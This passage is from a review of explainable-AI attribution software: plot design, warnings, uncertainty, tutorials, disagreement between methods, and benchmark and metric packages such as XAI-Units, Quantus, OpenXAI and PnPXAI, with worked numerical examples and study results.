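The evidence on chart type is better. Collaris, Liang and Willemsen ran two experiments with 546 people in total to compare bar charts with two designs familiar to SHAP users. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ended, to show how the scores add up. A force plot puts all the scores on a single line. Bar charts did as well as waterfall plots, even on properties that waterfall plots emphasise, and force plots seemed to do worse. The participants' skills and experience made no difference. A plain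 bar chart therefore looks like a good default, although reading a chart correctly is easier than noticing a fault in the model behind it.

### Errors and warnings

Software should raise an error when the result would be meaningless. SignXAI, for example, raises one when a network has a layer unsuitable for analysis. Users can't misread the heatmap because none is produced, though they might switch to a library that produces one.

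Warnings are for results that may or may not be useful, and users are more likely to notice them at the moment they apply. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) describes Retrograde, an extension to the notebook program JupyterLab. It analyses the user's code to trace where data came from, and shows notices while the person is still working. The notices cover missing data, protected characteristics, variables that stand in for those characteristics, and differences in how well the model works across groups.

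An attribution library could use the same approach for the spike at age 38. Before drawing the curve for age, it could count the people at each age and report that 38 is about twice as common as 37 or 39. That notice would be much more specific than a general reminder to check the data. But Retrograde deals with fairness during model building, so it isn't evidence that such a notice would stop anyone from misreading a SHAP plot.

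Libraries could also turn some of their written advice into checks. Scikit-learn's page has a warning box about bad models, because a feature that hardly matters to a bad model could be very important to a good one. The function calculates the model's score anyway, since the importance of feature $j$ is

$$i_j=s-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

where $s$ is the original score and $s_{k,j}$ is the score after shuffle number $k$. It could compare $s$ with the score of a model that always gives the same answer, and warn the user if the trained model is no better.

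### Uncertainty

Scikit-learn's permutation function shuffles each feature several times and returns the mean and standard deviation of its importance. In the diabetes example, which uses 30 shuffles, the top two features score 0.204 ± 0.050 and 0.176 ± 0.048. The example code prints only the four features whose mean importance is more than two standard deviations above zero.

Many readers would conclude from the overlap that the top two features are tied. But 0.050 is the spread of individual shuffles, and the average of 30 shuffles is much more certain:

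$$\frac{0.050}{\sqrt{30}}\approx0.009$$

The shuffles are therefore reasonable evidence that the first feature matters more to this model on these patients. They don't show how the ranking would change with different patients or a newly trained model.

The error bars in scikit-learn's *Feature importances with a forest of trees* show how much importance varies between the trees of one forest. The library also uses similar-looking ranges for something else, so a beginner needs a label to tell the two apart.

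*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes proposals to measure how much explanations vary and show users the result. It also points out that some of this variation reflects the model's actual behaviour. If that behaviour changes sharply between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too, and an error bar that treated the change as noise would hide important information about the model.

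Kaur and colleagues (2024) suggest that showing uncertainty could make people pay closer attention, as data visualisation researchers have argued. This is plausible but untested for attributions. Narrow error bars could also give people false confidence, because repeating a calculation doesn't correct a poor baseline or a fault in the data.

### Asking for an expectation first

People are good at explaining a pattern once they have seen it, like the participant who found a reason for widowed people's higher incomes. Software could therefore prompt users for a prediction before it shows the plot. For the census data, users could sketch how they expect income to change with age, and the software could then draw the model's curve over the sketch. Hardly anyone would sketch a spike at 38, so the one in the model's curve would stand out.

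Kaur and colleagues call such "forcing functions" promising but didn't test them. Their results also suggest a risk, because some participants used the tools only to confirm what they already believed. One said common sense was enough to guess the answers without looking at feature importance. A user who expects education to raise income, and sees that it does, may not notice that the data include education twice. Asking users what they expect would probably help them notice strange patterns more than faults that look normal.

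The order in which software shows its results can also lead users to stop investigating too early. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a five-participant study of a fairness tool, three participants looked at the overall score first and went on to specific measures only if it was low. If a high score had appeared at the top of the page, they might never have checked those measures.

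### Interactive follow-up

The case for interactive tools is that an explanation often raises another question. The review *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes interactivity as central to explanation because it lets people explore, ask follow-up questions and get more detail. In the weight-of-evidence study, all ten practitioners switched between scores for single features and scores for groups of features, and their most common request was for an easier way to switch than rerunning the code.

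The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues also tested whether interactive tools make people think harder. Forty-five people used either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, with an additive model, or Google's What-If Tool, with SHAP. Both dashboards let users change a person's details and see how the model's prediction changed. Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that people with dashboards would spend more time on the questions and answer more accurately.

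Contrary to both expectations, people with dashboards spent about as long on the questions (3.3 and 4.6 minutes) as people with ordinary plots, and were no more accurate.

For each question, one of the two correct options was easy to guess from common assumptions about income, and two of the three wrong options were plausible. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of answers.

| Group | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Hints used (of 5) | Chose the less obvious correct answer | Chose a plausible wrong answer |
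|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 4.2 | 3.1 | 55% | 35% |
| Additive model, plots | 3.3 | 1.4 | 33% | 46% |
| SHAP, plots | 3.5 | 1.5 | 26% | 38% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 4.5 | 3.2 | 25% | 45% |
| What-If Tool | 4.7 | 3.5 | 18% | 42% |

Using the dashboards took at least as much effort as working without a tool, but they helped people no more than the plots did. One What-If Tool user complained, "There are a ton of colors + words + toggles going on". Kaur and colleagues conclude that dashboard users, too, settled for plausible answers, apparently out of frustration.

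They also argue that many wrong answers came from choosing whatever looked most obvious in the plot. The last column supports this only weakly, since random guessing would produce 40%. People without a tool were much better at finding the less obvious correct answer, which is the clearer difference.

These were large dashboards with many controls, so the result may not apply to a single useful follow-up. In the insurance study, some versions of the website let people rearrange the explanation and see how other values of a feature would change the price. This raised satisfaction, but Bove and colleagues report no similar gain in understanding, and adding the explanatory text to it brought no extra benefit. They cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which an interactive interface improved understanding but took people more time.

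Kaur and colleagues suggest combining interactive features with writing code, since the people who wrote code did best. *Explainability in JupyterLab and Beyond* (2024) describes ways to build this into notebooks, where most interactive explanation tools don't run. One method synchronises the data in a plot with the data in the user's Python code. For example, a user could select people aged 38 in a plot and then list their records with ordinary code. The effect of this design on misuse is unknown.

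### Explanations without code

DashAI is free software for training models without programming. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to it: permutation importance, Kernel SHAP, and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They tested these on ten novices and ten experts in machine learning. Half of each group went through the explanations one at a time, and the other half generated all three and analysed them together.

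The order made no significant difference to satisfaction ($p=0.38$), though with only ten people in each condition, the study could have detected only a large effect. Participants were generally satisfied, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 on all eight statements in the questionnaire. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who were more critical of missing detail, but that difference was not quite significant.

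Abarca and colleagues also report success rates of at least 80% on every explanation task. But on the tasks that involved reading an explanation, participants succeeded if the explanation appeared and they interpreted it aloud; the interpretation didn't have to be right. Participants had also just watched a video on how to read each type of plot.

One rating suggests a misunderstanding. The median participant strongly agreed that the explanations "show me how accurate" the model is. Partial dependence and SHAP describe a model's outputs whether they are right or wrong, and permutation importance shows how far the score falls, not the score itself. Participants had seen accuracy results elsewhere in DashAI, so they may have been thinking of those. But if a novice took a clear SHAP plot as proof of an accurate model, that would be a serious mistake, and the ratings would still count them as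 satisfied.

Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations increased people's confidence in the model. They had no comparison group without explanations, so their conclusion rests on participants' own impressions. Greater confidence is also an improvement only if it is warranted.

### Tutorials

The ten practitioners in the weight-of-evidence study had one to 20 years of machine learning experience. They worked through a roughly 40-minute tutorial, with questions to check their understanding, and then used the tool on a model that sorted news articles into six categories.

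Seven participants struggled with prior class probabilities, which took up a third of their tutorial time on average. Most ignored these probabilities or used them incorrectly. They could still answer later questions that depended on the probabilities, possibly because the tool displayed the information they needed. People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers, including some with less experience. One participant couldn't imagine doing the study without the tutorial.

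*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* concludes that a tutorial should be an integral part of any such tool, even for experienced users. The study shows that experience in machine learning doesn't prepare people for every concept a tool relies on. It can't show how much the tutorial helped, because every participant had it, and careful people may both read for longer and answer better. The 2020 participants also had tutorials, and most still missed the planted faults.

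The 2024 experiment provides some indirect support. People with a more accurate idea of what their tool could do were less likely to choose a wrong answer just because it looked right in the plot, although the correlation was weak (−0.27). However, few people would volunteer for 40 minutes of instruction when they think they can get an answer from a plot in one minute.

### Pages that say when not to use a method

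Many libraries teach through a gallery of examples that users can copy and adapt. These examples teach the commands quickly but can leave out the judgement that should come first. *Naive Bias[tm] and Fairness Tooling*, a developer's blog post, criticises a tutorial for Facet, the Boston Consulting Group's explanation package, on these grounds. The tutorial demonstrates the package's techniques on a dataset that the post considers unsuitable, without telling readers to understand the data before modelling it. Readers are likely to treat an official example as the proper method.

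Scikit-learn's page on permutation importance is a better model because it covers misleading results as well as commands. One section deals with impurity-based importance, an older measure for decision trees. Impurity is how mixed the classes are in a group of examples, and a common formula for it is

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$. A group split evenly between two classes has an impurity of 0.5, while one split 90 to 10 has 0.18. The importance of a feature is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it.

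According to scikit-learn's documentation, impurity-based feature importance is strongly biased towards features with many different values. In a column of random numbers, for example, every row has a different value, so a tree can usually find a threshold that happens to separate a few examples of one class. The column gets credit for this split even though the split is useless on new data, because the importance is calculated from the training data. The documentation recommends calculating permutation importance on new data instead.

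The same page then explains where permutation importance fails. If two features are strongly correlated and the software shuffles one, the model can still get much of the information from the other. A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the correct output equals a feature $a$ with a variance of 1, and the data contain $k$ identical copies of $a$. If the model averages the copies, shuffling one of them lowers $R^2$ by

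$$\frac{2}{k^2}$$

With one copy, the importance is 2. With two copies, each has an importance of 0.5, and with ten, each has 0.02. All ten would look negligible, even though the model uses nothing else.

Scikit-learn's example uses a breast cancer dataset in which every feature appears unimportant. The page shows the misleading chart, describes the conclusion a naive reader would draw from it, and suggests grouping correlated features and keeping one from each group. This is more useful than a general warning that correlation can affect the results, because readers can compare the chart with their own.

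Bove and colleagues want something similar for all explanation methods, modelled on the "model cards" that describe what a model is for and where it fails. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) suggest starting from who needs the explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. A doctor and a software developer would then get different advice about the same model. Both proposals are sensible, but neither comes with a test of whether such pages change what people do.

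Documentation can only reduce misuse if users read it. In the 2024 experiment, people without a tool read documentation far more often than people with one, probably because they needed it to get any result. Users of a library that draws its plot in one line don't have that need, so the most important warnings should be beside the plot. Four of the five people in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* asked for something similar, a home page with the main scores and a short text on the default values and the reasons for them.

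### Ignored warnings and lost users

Many of these remedies may fail because people ignore warnings and abandon software that slows them down. Kaur and colleagues largely agree that people ignore warnings, and think designers should assume that people will never pay attention to everything on the screen. But they reject the idea that software should always be as easy as possible to use. In their experiment, people who found their setup more usable put in less effort. People who suspected errors in the data were more accurate, as were people with low confidence.

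These correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.30 in size, and they don't show that making software harder to use would make people more accurate. The dashboards, for example, were hard to use, and their users did badly. The group without a tool seems to have benefited from the kind of work they had to do.

The experiment can't show whether people would put up with that work in ordinary life. Participants received a $25 gift card for finishing, and the researchers gave hints and links to the group that had no tool because they feared that many would otherwise drop out. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that many practitioners choose a method for its convenience, so a library that made users answer questions before every plot would probably lose users to one that didn't.

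As with warnings about defaults, designers could interrupt users only for specific problems, such as a suspiciously common value, two nearly identical features or a model no better than guessing. Labels and shared scales avoid interruptions because they don't require the user to do anything.

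## Can the software check whether an explanation is right?

Labels and warnings can help people read an attribution, but they don't show whether it is right. Scikit-learn can score a prediction against a known answer, but nobody has a list of correct attributions for a real model. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantus* that researchers don't even agree on a definition of a correct explanation.

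Explanations can be tested on artificial data, because whoever writes the formula for the labels knows which features matter. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) explains that this test can fail when features are correlated. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A and B are correlated with C and D. A trained model may use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An attribution that correctly named C and D would then count as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by generating features that are independent of one another, so any accurate model has to use the right ones, but features in real tables are rarely independent.

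An explanation can fail in three ways: the code may contain a mistake, correct code may produce scores that don't match what the model does, or scores that do match may not help the reader. Software can check the code fairly well. It can test whether the scores match the model only by relying on assumptions that someone has to choose, and it can't test whether they help readers without human participants.

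### When methods disagree

People who can't check one explanation often compare several. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They saw a conflict when the methods gave different top features, ranked the features differently or gave them opposite signs. Different numbers didn't bother them, since 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

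Krishna and colleagues call this the disagreement problem. One of their measures is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|T_k(e)\cap T_k(e')|}{k}$$

where $T_k(e)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $e$, ignoring signs. They also compared the order and the signs, using six methods on tables, text and images.

One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods agreed more on which five features mattered most, but that measure was lenient here because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so agreement could never fall below 60%.

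On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which segments mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the results stabilized, so random noise can't explain much of the disagreement.

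In some of these conflicts, both rankings are correct because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures slopes and the second measures contributions. For $3a+2b$ at $(1,2)$, the slopes are 3 and 2, which puts $a$ first, while the contributions are 3 and 4, which puts $b$ first.

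In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and input times gradient in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were general beliefs about a method, such as that it was newer or had better theory. In another 32%, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition undermines much of the purpose of explanations, because one that looks wrong may reveal a fault in the model.

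The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to settle such conflicts. That figure is based on the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as choosing the method with the best documentation, and five didn't know what to do. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

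*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right. In the climate example, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP produced nearly identical maps with a baseline of zero, and both maps were useless for finding the regions that signal warming.

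### Checking the code

Agreement is better evidence when two programs are supposed to implement the same method. Koenen and Wright tested innsight this way against five Python packages: Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate, SHAP and deeplift. They generated 1,600 small, untrained networks from 32 designs, fed each 16 random inputs, and compared the scores. They attributed differences of up to $10^{-6}$ to rounding.

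Most results matched. The larger differences came mainly from choices that the name of a method leaves open:

| Method | Package that differed from innsight | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | deeplift | Gradients taken at the middle of each step instead of the end |
| Deep SHAP | SHAP | Different treatment of layers that keep only the largest value |
| One rule for layer-wise relevance propagation | iNNvestigate | Different treatment of the constants that a layer adds |

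The choice in the first row can matter when there are few steps. For $f(x)=x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact score is 1. With ten steps, gradients from the middle of each step give exactly 1, and gradients from the end give 1.1. With 50 steps, gradients from the end give 1.02. A user who switched packages could mistake this difference for a change in the model.

Comparing packages can't catch a mistake that they all share, but some methods have properties that a program can test on its own. Alber's printed script for Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients from 32 steps but never divides by 32, so every score is 32 times too large. The heatmap looks normal because the drawing code rescales it. Checking that the scores add up to the change in output would reveal the mistake.

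### Models built by hand

Programmers use unit tests to check one behaviour of their software at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to attribution in *XAI-Units*. They set each network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they know exactly how it works. Their package pairs each network with suitable data and a measure of error.

The table gives average squared errors for some of the hand-built networks. Lower is better, and the sizes are comparable only within a row.

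| Behaviour built into the network | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A zero carries information | 11.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| True if any feature is true | 3.29 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

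All four methods pass the simplest test, but none passes every test. Input times gradient fails worst, probably because the slope at one point can be a poor guide to a feature's whole effect. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity but have quite different errors. Lee and colleagues blame the linear model inside Kernel SHAP, but too few samples seems a more likely cause, because the regression returns exact Shapley values when it uses every subset of features.

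In one network, Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a layer-by-layer method that Deep SHAP builds on, gave large scores to features that should have scored zero, with an average error of 62.9. These features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. The final softmax step cancels these additions, so the features have no effect on the probabilities.

The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the raw scores and then normalising the result by subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. Captum normalised explanations of the probabilities but not of the raw scores. When Lee and colleagues switched to raw scores, the error fell to 0.991, and when they also normalised, it fell to zero. On an ordinary trained network, the same code had an error of only 0.002, so a developer who tested only trained networks could easily have missed the problem.

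For most of the networks that have an answer key, Lee and colleagues calculate the correct score by setting features to zero, so the key assumes a zero baseline. The test in the second row of the table is meant for cases such as a heart rate of zero, which should get a nonzero score. But replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing, so the correct score under the paper's formula is zero. Three methods get full marks on this test because their scores match the assumption it was meant to challenge.

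The key also depends on the order in which it removes features. Suppose the weight of $x$ is 1 if $c=0$ and 3 if $c=1$. At $x=1$ and $c=1$, the output is 3. The key removes $x$ first, so $x$ gets all 3 points and $c$ gets none. Shapley values average over both orders and give 2 to $x$ and 1 to $c$. This split is reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

XAI-Units also tests language models. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reply with one particular Chinese word whenever a rare English word appeared in the prompt. A correct explanation should attribute that reply mostly to the rare word. On a more strongly trained model, Feature Ablation scored 1.00 and Shapley sampling 0.67, but Integrated Gradients scored only 0.04. On a more gently trained model, no method scored above 0.08, although that model also responded to the rare word every time. A method's good score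 on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even when the two models behave alike.

### Removing features to see what happens

Users have to explain models that nobody built by hand, and the most common automatic test of those explanations is perturbation analysis, which Alber describes for images. The software divides the image into regions and ranks them by their attribution scores. It replaces the top region with something uninformative, runs the model again and records the output. Then it replaces the next region as well, and so on down the list. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly.

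One way to turn the fall into a number is to average it over all the steps:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the total number of replacements. Take $f=5a+3b+2c$ with every feature at 1, and replace features with zero. Removing $a$, $b$ and then $c$ lowers the output from 10 to 5, 2 and 0, for an average drop of 5.75. The reverse order gives 4.25, so the test prefers the ranking that starts with $a$.

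The hard part is choosing the replacement. For $f=ab$ at $(2,3)$, where the output is 6, Integrated Gradients ranks $a$ first with a baseline of $(0,2)$ and $b$ first with a baseline of $(1,0)$. If the test takes its replacements from $(0,2)$, removing $a$ lowers the output by 6 and removing $b$ lowers it by 2. If it takes them from $(1,0)$, the drops are 3 for $a$ and 6 for $b$. The table shows the average drop for each ranking.

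| Ranking | Replacements from (0, 2) | Replacements from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ first, from baseline (0, 2) | **4.00** | 3.00 |
| $b$ first, from baseline (1, 0) | 2.67 | **4.00** |

Each baseline scores best on the test that uses its own values, so a user who let software pick the baseline this way would learn only which baseline the test used.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values instead, on the grounds that a region matters if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. This avoids favouring a single colour, but random noise is also a choice. An image covered in noisy squares looks unlike any of the training images, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the model has lost the evidence it relied on.

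One check is to remove the top features from the data and retrain the model, so that it is trained on inputs with those gaps. Krishna and colleagues object that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. The test also measures how well a new model performs without those features, which isn't quite the same as how much the original model relied on them.

A newer proposal uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should when nobody knows the correct output. One rule in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) is that changing a feature with a larger score should move the output more than changing a feature with a smaller score by the same amount. This rule suits gradients, but it would reject the correct contributions for $3a+2b$ at $(1,2)$, which are 3 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, because the output changes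 more with $a$.

### Packages of metrics

Several packages collect such tests so that users don't have to program them. Quantus has more than 30, and running one takes two lines:

```python
test = quantus.PixelFlipping(perturb_baseline="black", abs=True)
scores = test(model, images, labels, attributions)
```

This looks much like scikit-learn, with settings in the first line and data in the second. The settings matter as much here as they do for the attribution. With `perturb_baseline="black"`, the test can't measure the effect of black pixels because it replaces them with black. Integrated Gradients has the same problem with a black baseline. With `abs=True`, the test ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so the first pixels it removes may include some that counted against the class, and removing those would raise the output.

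Quantus sorts its tests into six groups:

| Group | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with high scores affect the output more |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays similar after small changes to the input |
| Localisation | Whether the scores fall on the object in the image |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation uses few features |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model or the labels |
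| Axiomatic | Whether the method has properties such as completeness |

A good result in one group of measures can mean little by itself. For example, an explanation that was the same for every input would be perfectly robust. An accurate explanation of a bad model can also score poorly on localisation. When Lee and colleagues trained an image network on data in which the background helped to predict the shape, the share of attribution on the shape fell from about 95% to about 50%. The lower figure was probably accurate, because the network was using the background.

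The OpenXAI package adds ready-made datasets, trained models and rankings of methods. A user creates `Evaluator(model, metric='PGI')` and calls `evaluate`. PGI measures how much the prediction changes when the software perturbs the features that an explanation ranks highest. These are some of its results for a logistic regression on census data, where higher is better:

| Method | Top features that match the answer key | PGI |
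|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 99.9% | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100% | 0.124 |
| LIME | 92.4% | 0.126 |
| SHAP | 36.3% | 0.062 |
| Input times gradient | 35.9% | 0.062 |
| Random scores | 18.8% | 0.043 |

The answer key in this table seems to be the model's coefficients, since the plain gradient, which is proportional to them, matches it almost perfectly. SHAP scores should not match it, because they measure contributions, which also depend on each person's values. A beginner would probably conclude from the mismatch that SHAP is a poor method. Integrated Gradients normally measures contributions too, so it could match the coefficients for everyone only if this version left out the usual multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

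The ranking also changes with the property measured. LIME has the highest PGI in the table, but it did about as badly as random scores in Agarwal and colleagues' stability tests on logistic regression. Integrated Gradients did best in those tests.

### Metrics that contradict each other

Explanation methods can reasonably rank differently on different properties, but their rankings also conflict between measures of the same property. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which the method that ranked highest on one faithfulness metric often ranked lowest on another. They conclude that researchers should use several metrics and report where they differ, rather than rely on any single one.

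Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two metrics for evaluating explanations of text classifiers. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the words named in the explanation are removed, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those words are kept, so a small drop is good. Suppose a film review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "recommend", and a classifier gives it a 100% chance of being positive. The classifier adds 60 percentage points if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and 40 if it contains "recommend".

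| Word named by the explanation | Drop when the software removes it | Drop when it is the only word left |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | **40** |
| "recommend" | **40** | 60 |

Removing "superb" changes nothing because "brilliant" is still there, so "recommend" scores better on comprehensiveness. On its own, "superb" supports more of the prediction than "recommend" does, so it scores better on sufficiency. Both metrics are accurate, and the choice depends on whether an editor wants the word whose removal changes the prediction most (comprehensiveness) or the strongest single piece of evidence (sufficiency).

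In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that most such conflicts have this cause. An explanation is faithful only if it makes a true claim about the model, but a list of scores doesn't specify what that claim is. Anyone choosing a metric therefore has to justify it by how people will use the explanation.

One example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the main reasons for the rejection. Official guidance allows lenders to compare a rejected applicant with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a third comparison, with an approved reference profile. A perturbation test for such notices should take its replacement values from one of these comparisons rather than using zeros or noise.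 The guidance narrows the choice but still allows more than one comparison, so two careful auditors could rank the same notices differently.

The developers of metric packages know about these problems. Hedström and colleagues show that changing how a test replaces pixels can change which method scores best, and they added warnings and guidance to Quantus. Seth and Sankarapu still criticise Quantus over the difficulty of aligning explanations with human judgment, and OpenXAI for relying on synthetic data. The second criticism is overstated, because OpenXAI also includes seven real datasets, but real data don't solve the main problem because they come without correct attributions.

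### Does the explanation help anyone?

None of these metrics measures whether people do better with an explanation than without one. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, SHAP helped with one task and LIME with the other, which a single quality score for each method couldn't have predicted.

It is better to give people a task with a known answer and count their mistakes, as Chen and colleagues did, than to ask them whether an explanation looks right. Hedström and colleagues consider humans questionable judges of quality. Developers could first try the task on a neural network, as Chen's team also did. If the network fails, the explanation may lack the information users need, and developers can learn this before recruiting anyone. People may still fail at a task the network can do, as the crowdworkers often did.

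## Can choosing and reading explanations be left to software?

A uniform interface makes explanation methods easy to swap, but the user still has to know which one to run. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks what they could change to get approved. A counterfactual explanation answers this question by giving the smallest change to the input that reverses the prediction. SHAP instead shows how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the rejection, which doesn't tell them what to change. A library may offer both methods through nearly identical calls without indicating which one suits the question.

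### The selection problem

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that the difficulty of choosing an explanation method is a fault of interface design. Each method answers a particular kind of question, so only some methods can resolve a given doubt. Users express their doubts in ordinary language, but the software requires the name of a method. To translate reliably from one to the other, users would need to know what every method does before seeing any explanation.

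In symbols, a user's doubt is $\omega=(x,y,\varphi)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the prediction and $\varphi$ is the gap in the user's understanding. If $E^*(\omega)$ is the set of methods that would resolve the doubt, the selection problem occurs when the user picks a method $\hat e$ outside that set:

$$\hat e\notin E^*(\omega)$$

The software can't detect when a user has chosen the wrong method for their question, because it receives the method's name but not the question. The user may not notice either, since the result looks like any other explanation.

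Vlases and Morrison have little direct evidence that users choose badly. They rely mainly on the existence of the XAI Question Bank, a published list of questions people ask about AI systems, and suggest that researchers test the claim. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues offers some support, since 23.5% of respondents who had used post-hoc methods said they hadn't known which to choose. Most of them were academics, so the share may be higher among non-specialists. The figure also leaves out anyone who chose the wrong method without realising it.

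The proposed solution is a language model that classifies the user's typed question and calls a suitable explanation method. Vlases and Morrison sketch this design for medical images, with four explanation methods and a "Smart" mode that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users who already know which method they want can select it directly. Nobody has tested the design on users, and Vlases and Morrison leave for future work a comparison with the same methods used without the language model.

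The design also has a logical gap. Vlases and Morrison describe the go-between as a function from the user's words to a suitable method, but they point out that two people can ask the same question for different reasons and need different methods. "Why did the model reject this application?" might call for a counterfactual if the applicant asks it, and for SHAP scores if an auditor does. A function that receives only the words would return the same method for both. The go-between would need to ask what the person wants the answer for, a possibility Vlases and Morrison mention. It would also need to ask what to compare the input with, because choosing Integrated Gradients doesn't determine the baseline.

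### A similar go-between, tested on 306 people

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had already tested something similar. Participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the advice of an AI model that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. Four of the five groups could also get explanations from the OmniXAI library, which the researchers had matched to common questions:

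| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which features mattered most for this prediction? | SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Counterfactual |
| What would the model predict for different details? | What-if tool |
| How does one feature affect predictions in general? | Partial dependence plot |
| Which sequence of steps led to this prediction? | Decision tree |

One group opened the explanations from a dashboard. Two groups used a chat where they picked questions with buttons, and one of these chats also steered people towards the features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The last group typed questions to an agent based on GPT-4, which chose a method, ran it and described the result.

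| Explanations | Final accuracy | Kept a correct first answer when the AI disagreed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Chat with buttons and steering | 64% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations were much more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed, and the GPT-4 group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. Parasuraman and Riley call this kind of overreliance misuse. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, made worse by fluent conversation, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

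They also report that the GPT-4 group understood the features significantly less well than the other groups with explanations. However, they measured understanding by asking people which three features had influenced their own decision and comparing the answers with SHAP's ranking. A low score could therefore mean that someone disagreed with the model, not that they misunderstood it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the GPT-4 results. He and colleagues added that group after registering their study plan. The advice was right 70% of the time, so each person had only about three chances to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might choose methods better but might also describe bad advice more persuasively. The agent both chose the methods and described the results, so the study can't show which did the harm.

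Other researchers have tested the descriptions separately, usually by having a language model turn SHAP scores into prose. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) points out that earlier studies asked whether people found such text clear, convincing or easy to use, but not whether they felt they better understood the model being explained. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asks whether these narratives help people decide, and concludes in its subtitle that they are "Trust Heuristics Rather Than Decision Aids".

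### Automatic selection in PnPXAI

*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python framework of the same name. The user gives a trained model and some data to a function called `AutoExplanation` and doesn't have to answer any questions.

The software first traces the model to find out which layers it has and how they connect. For a model without layers, such as a decision tree, it records only basic information. It then looks up which methods work with that architecture and type of data. When ResNet50, a standard image network, is used to answer questions about pictures, nine methods remain, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The software drops Grad-CAM, which it lists as suitable for images but not for text.

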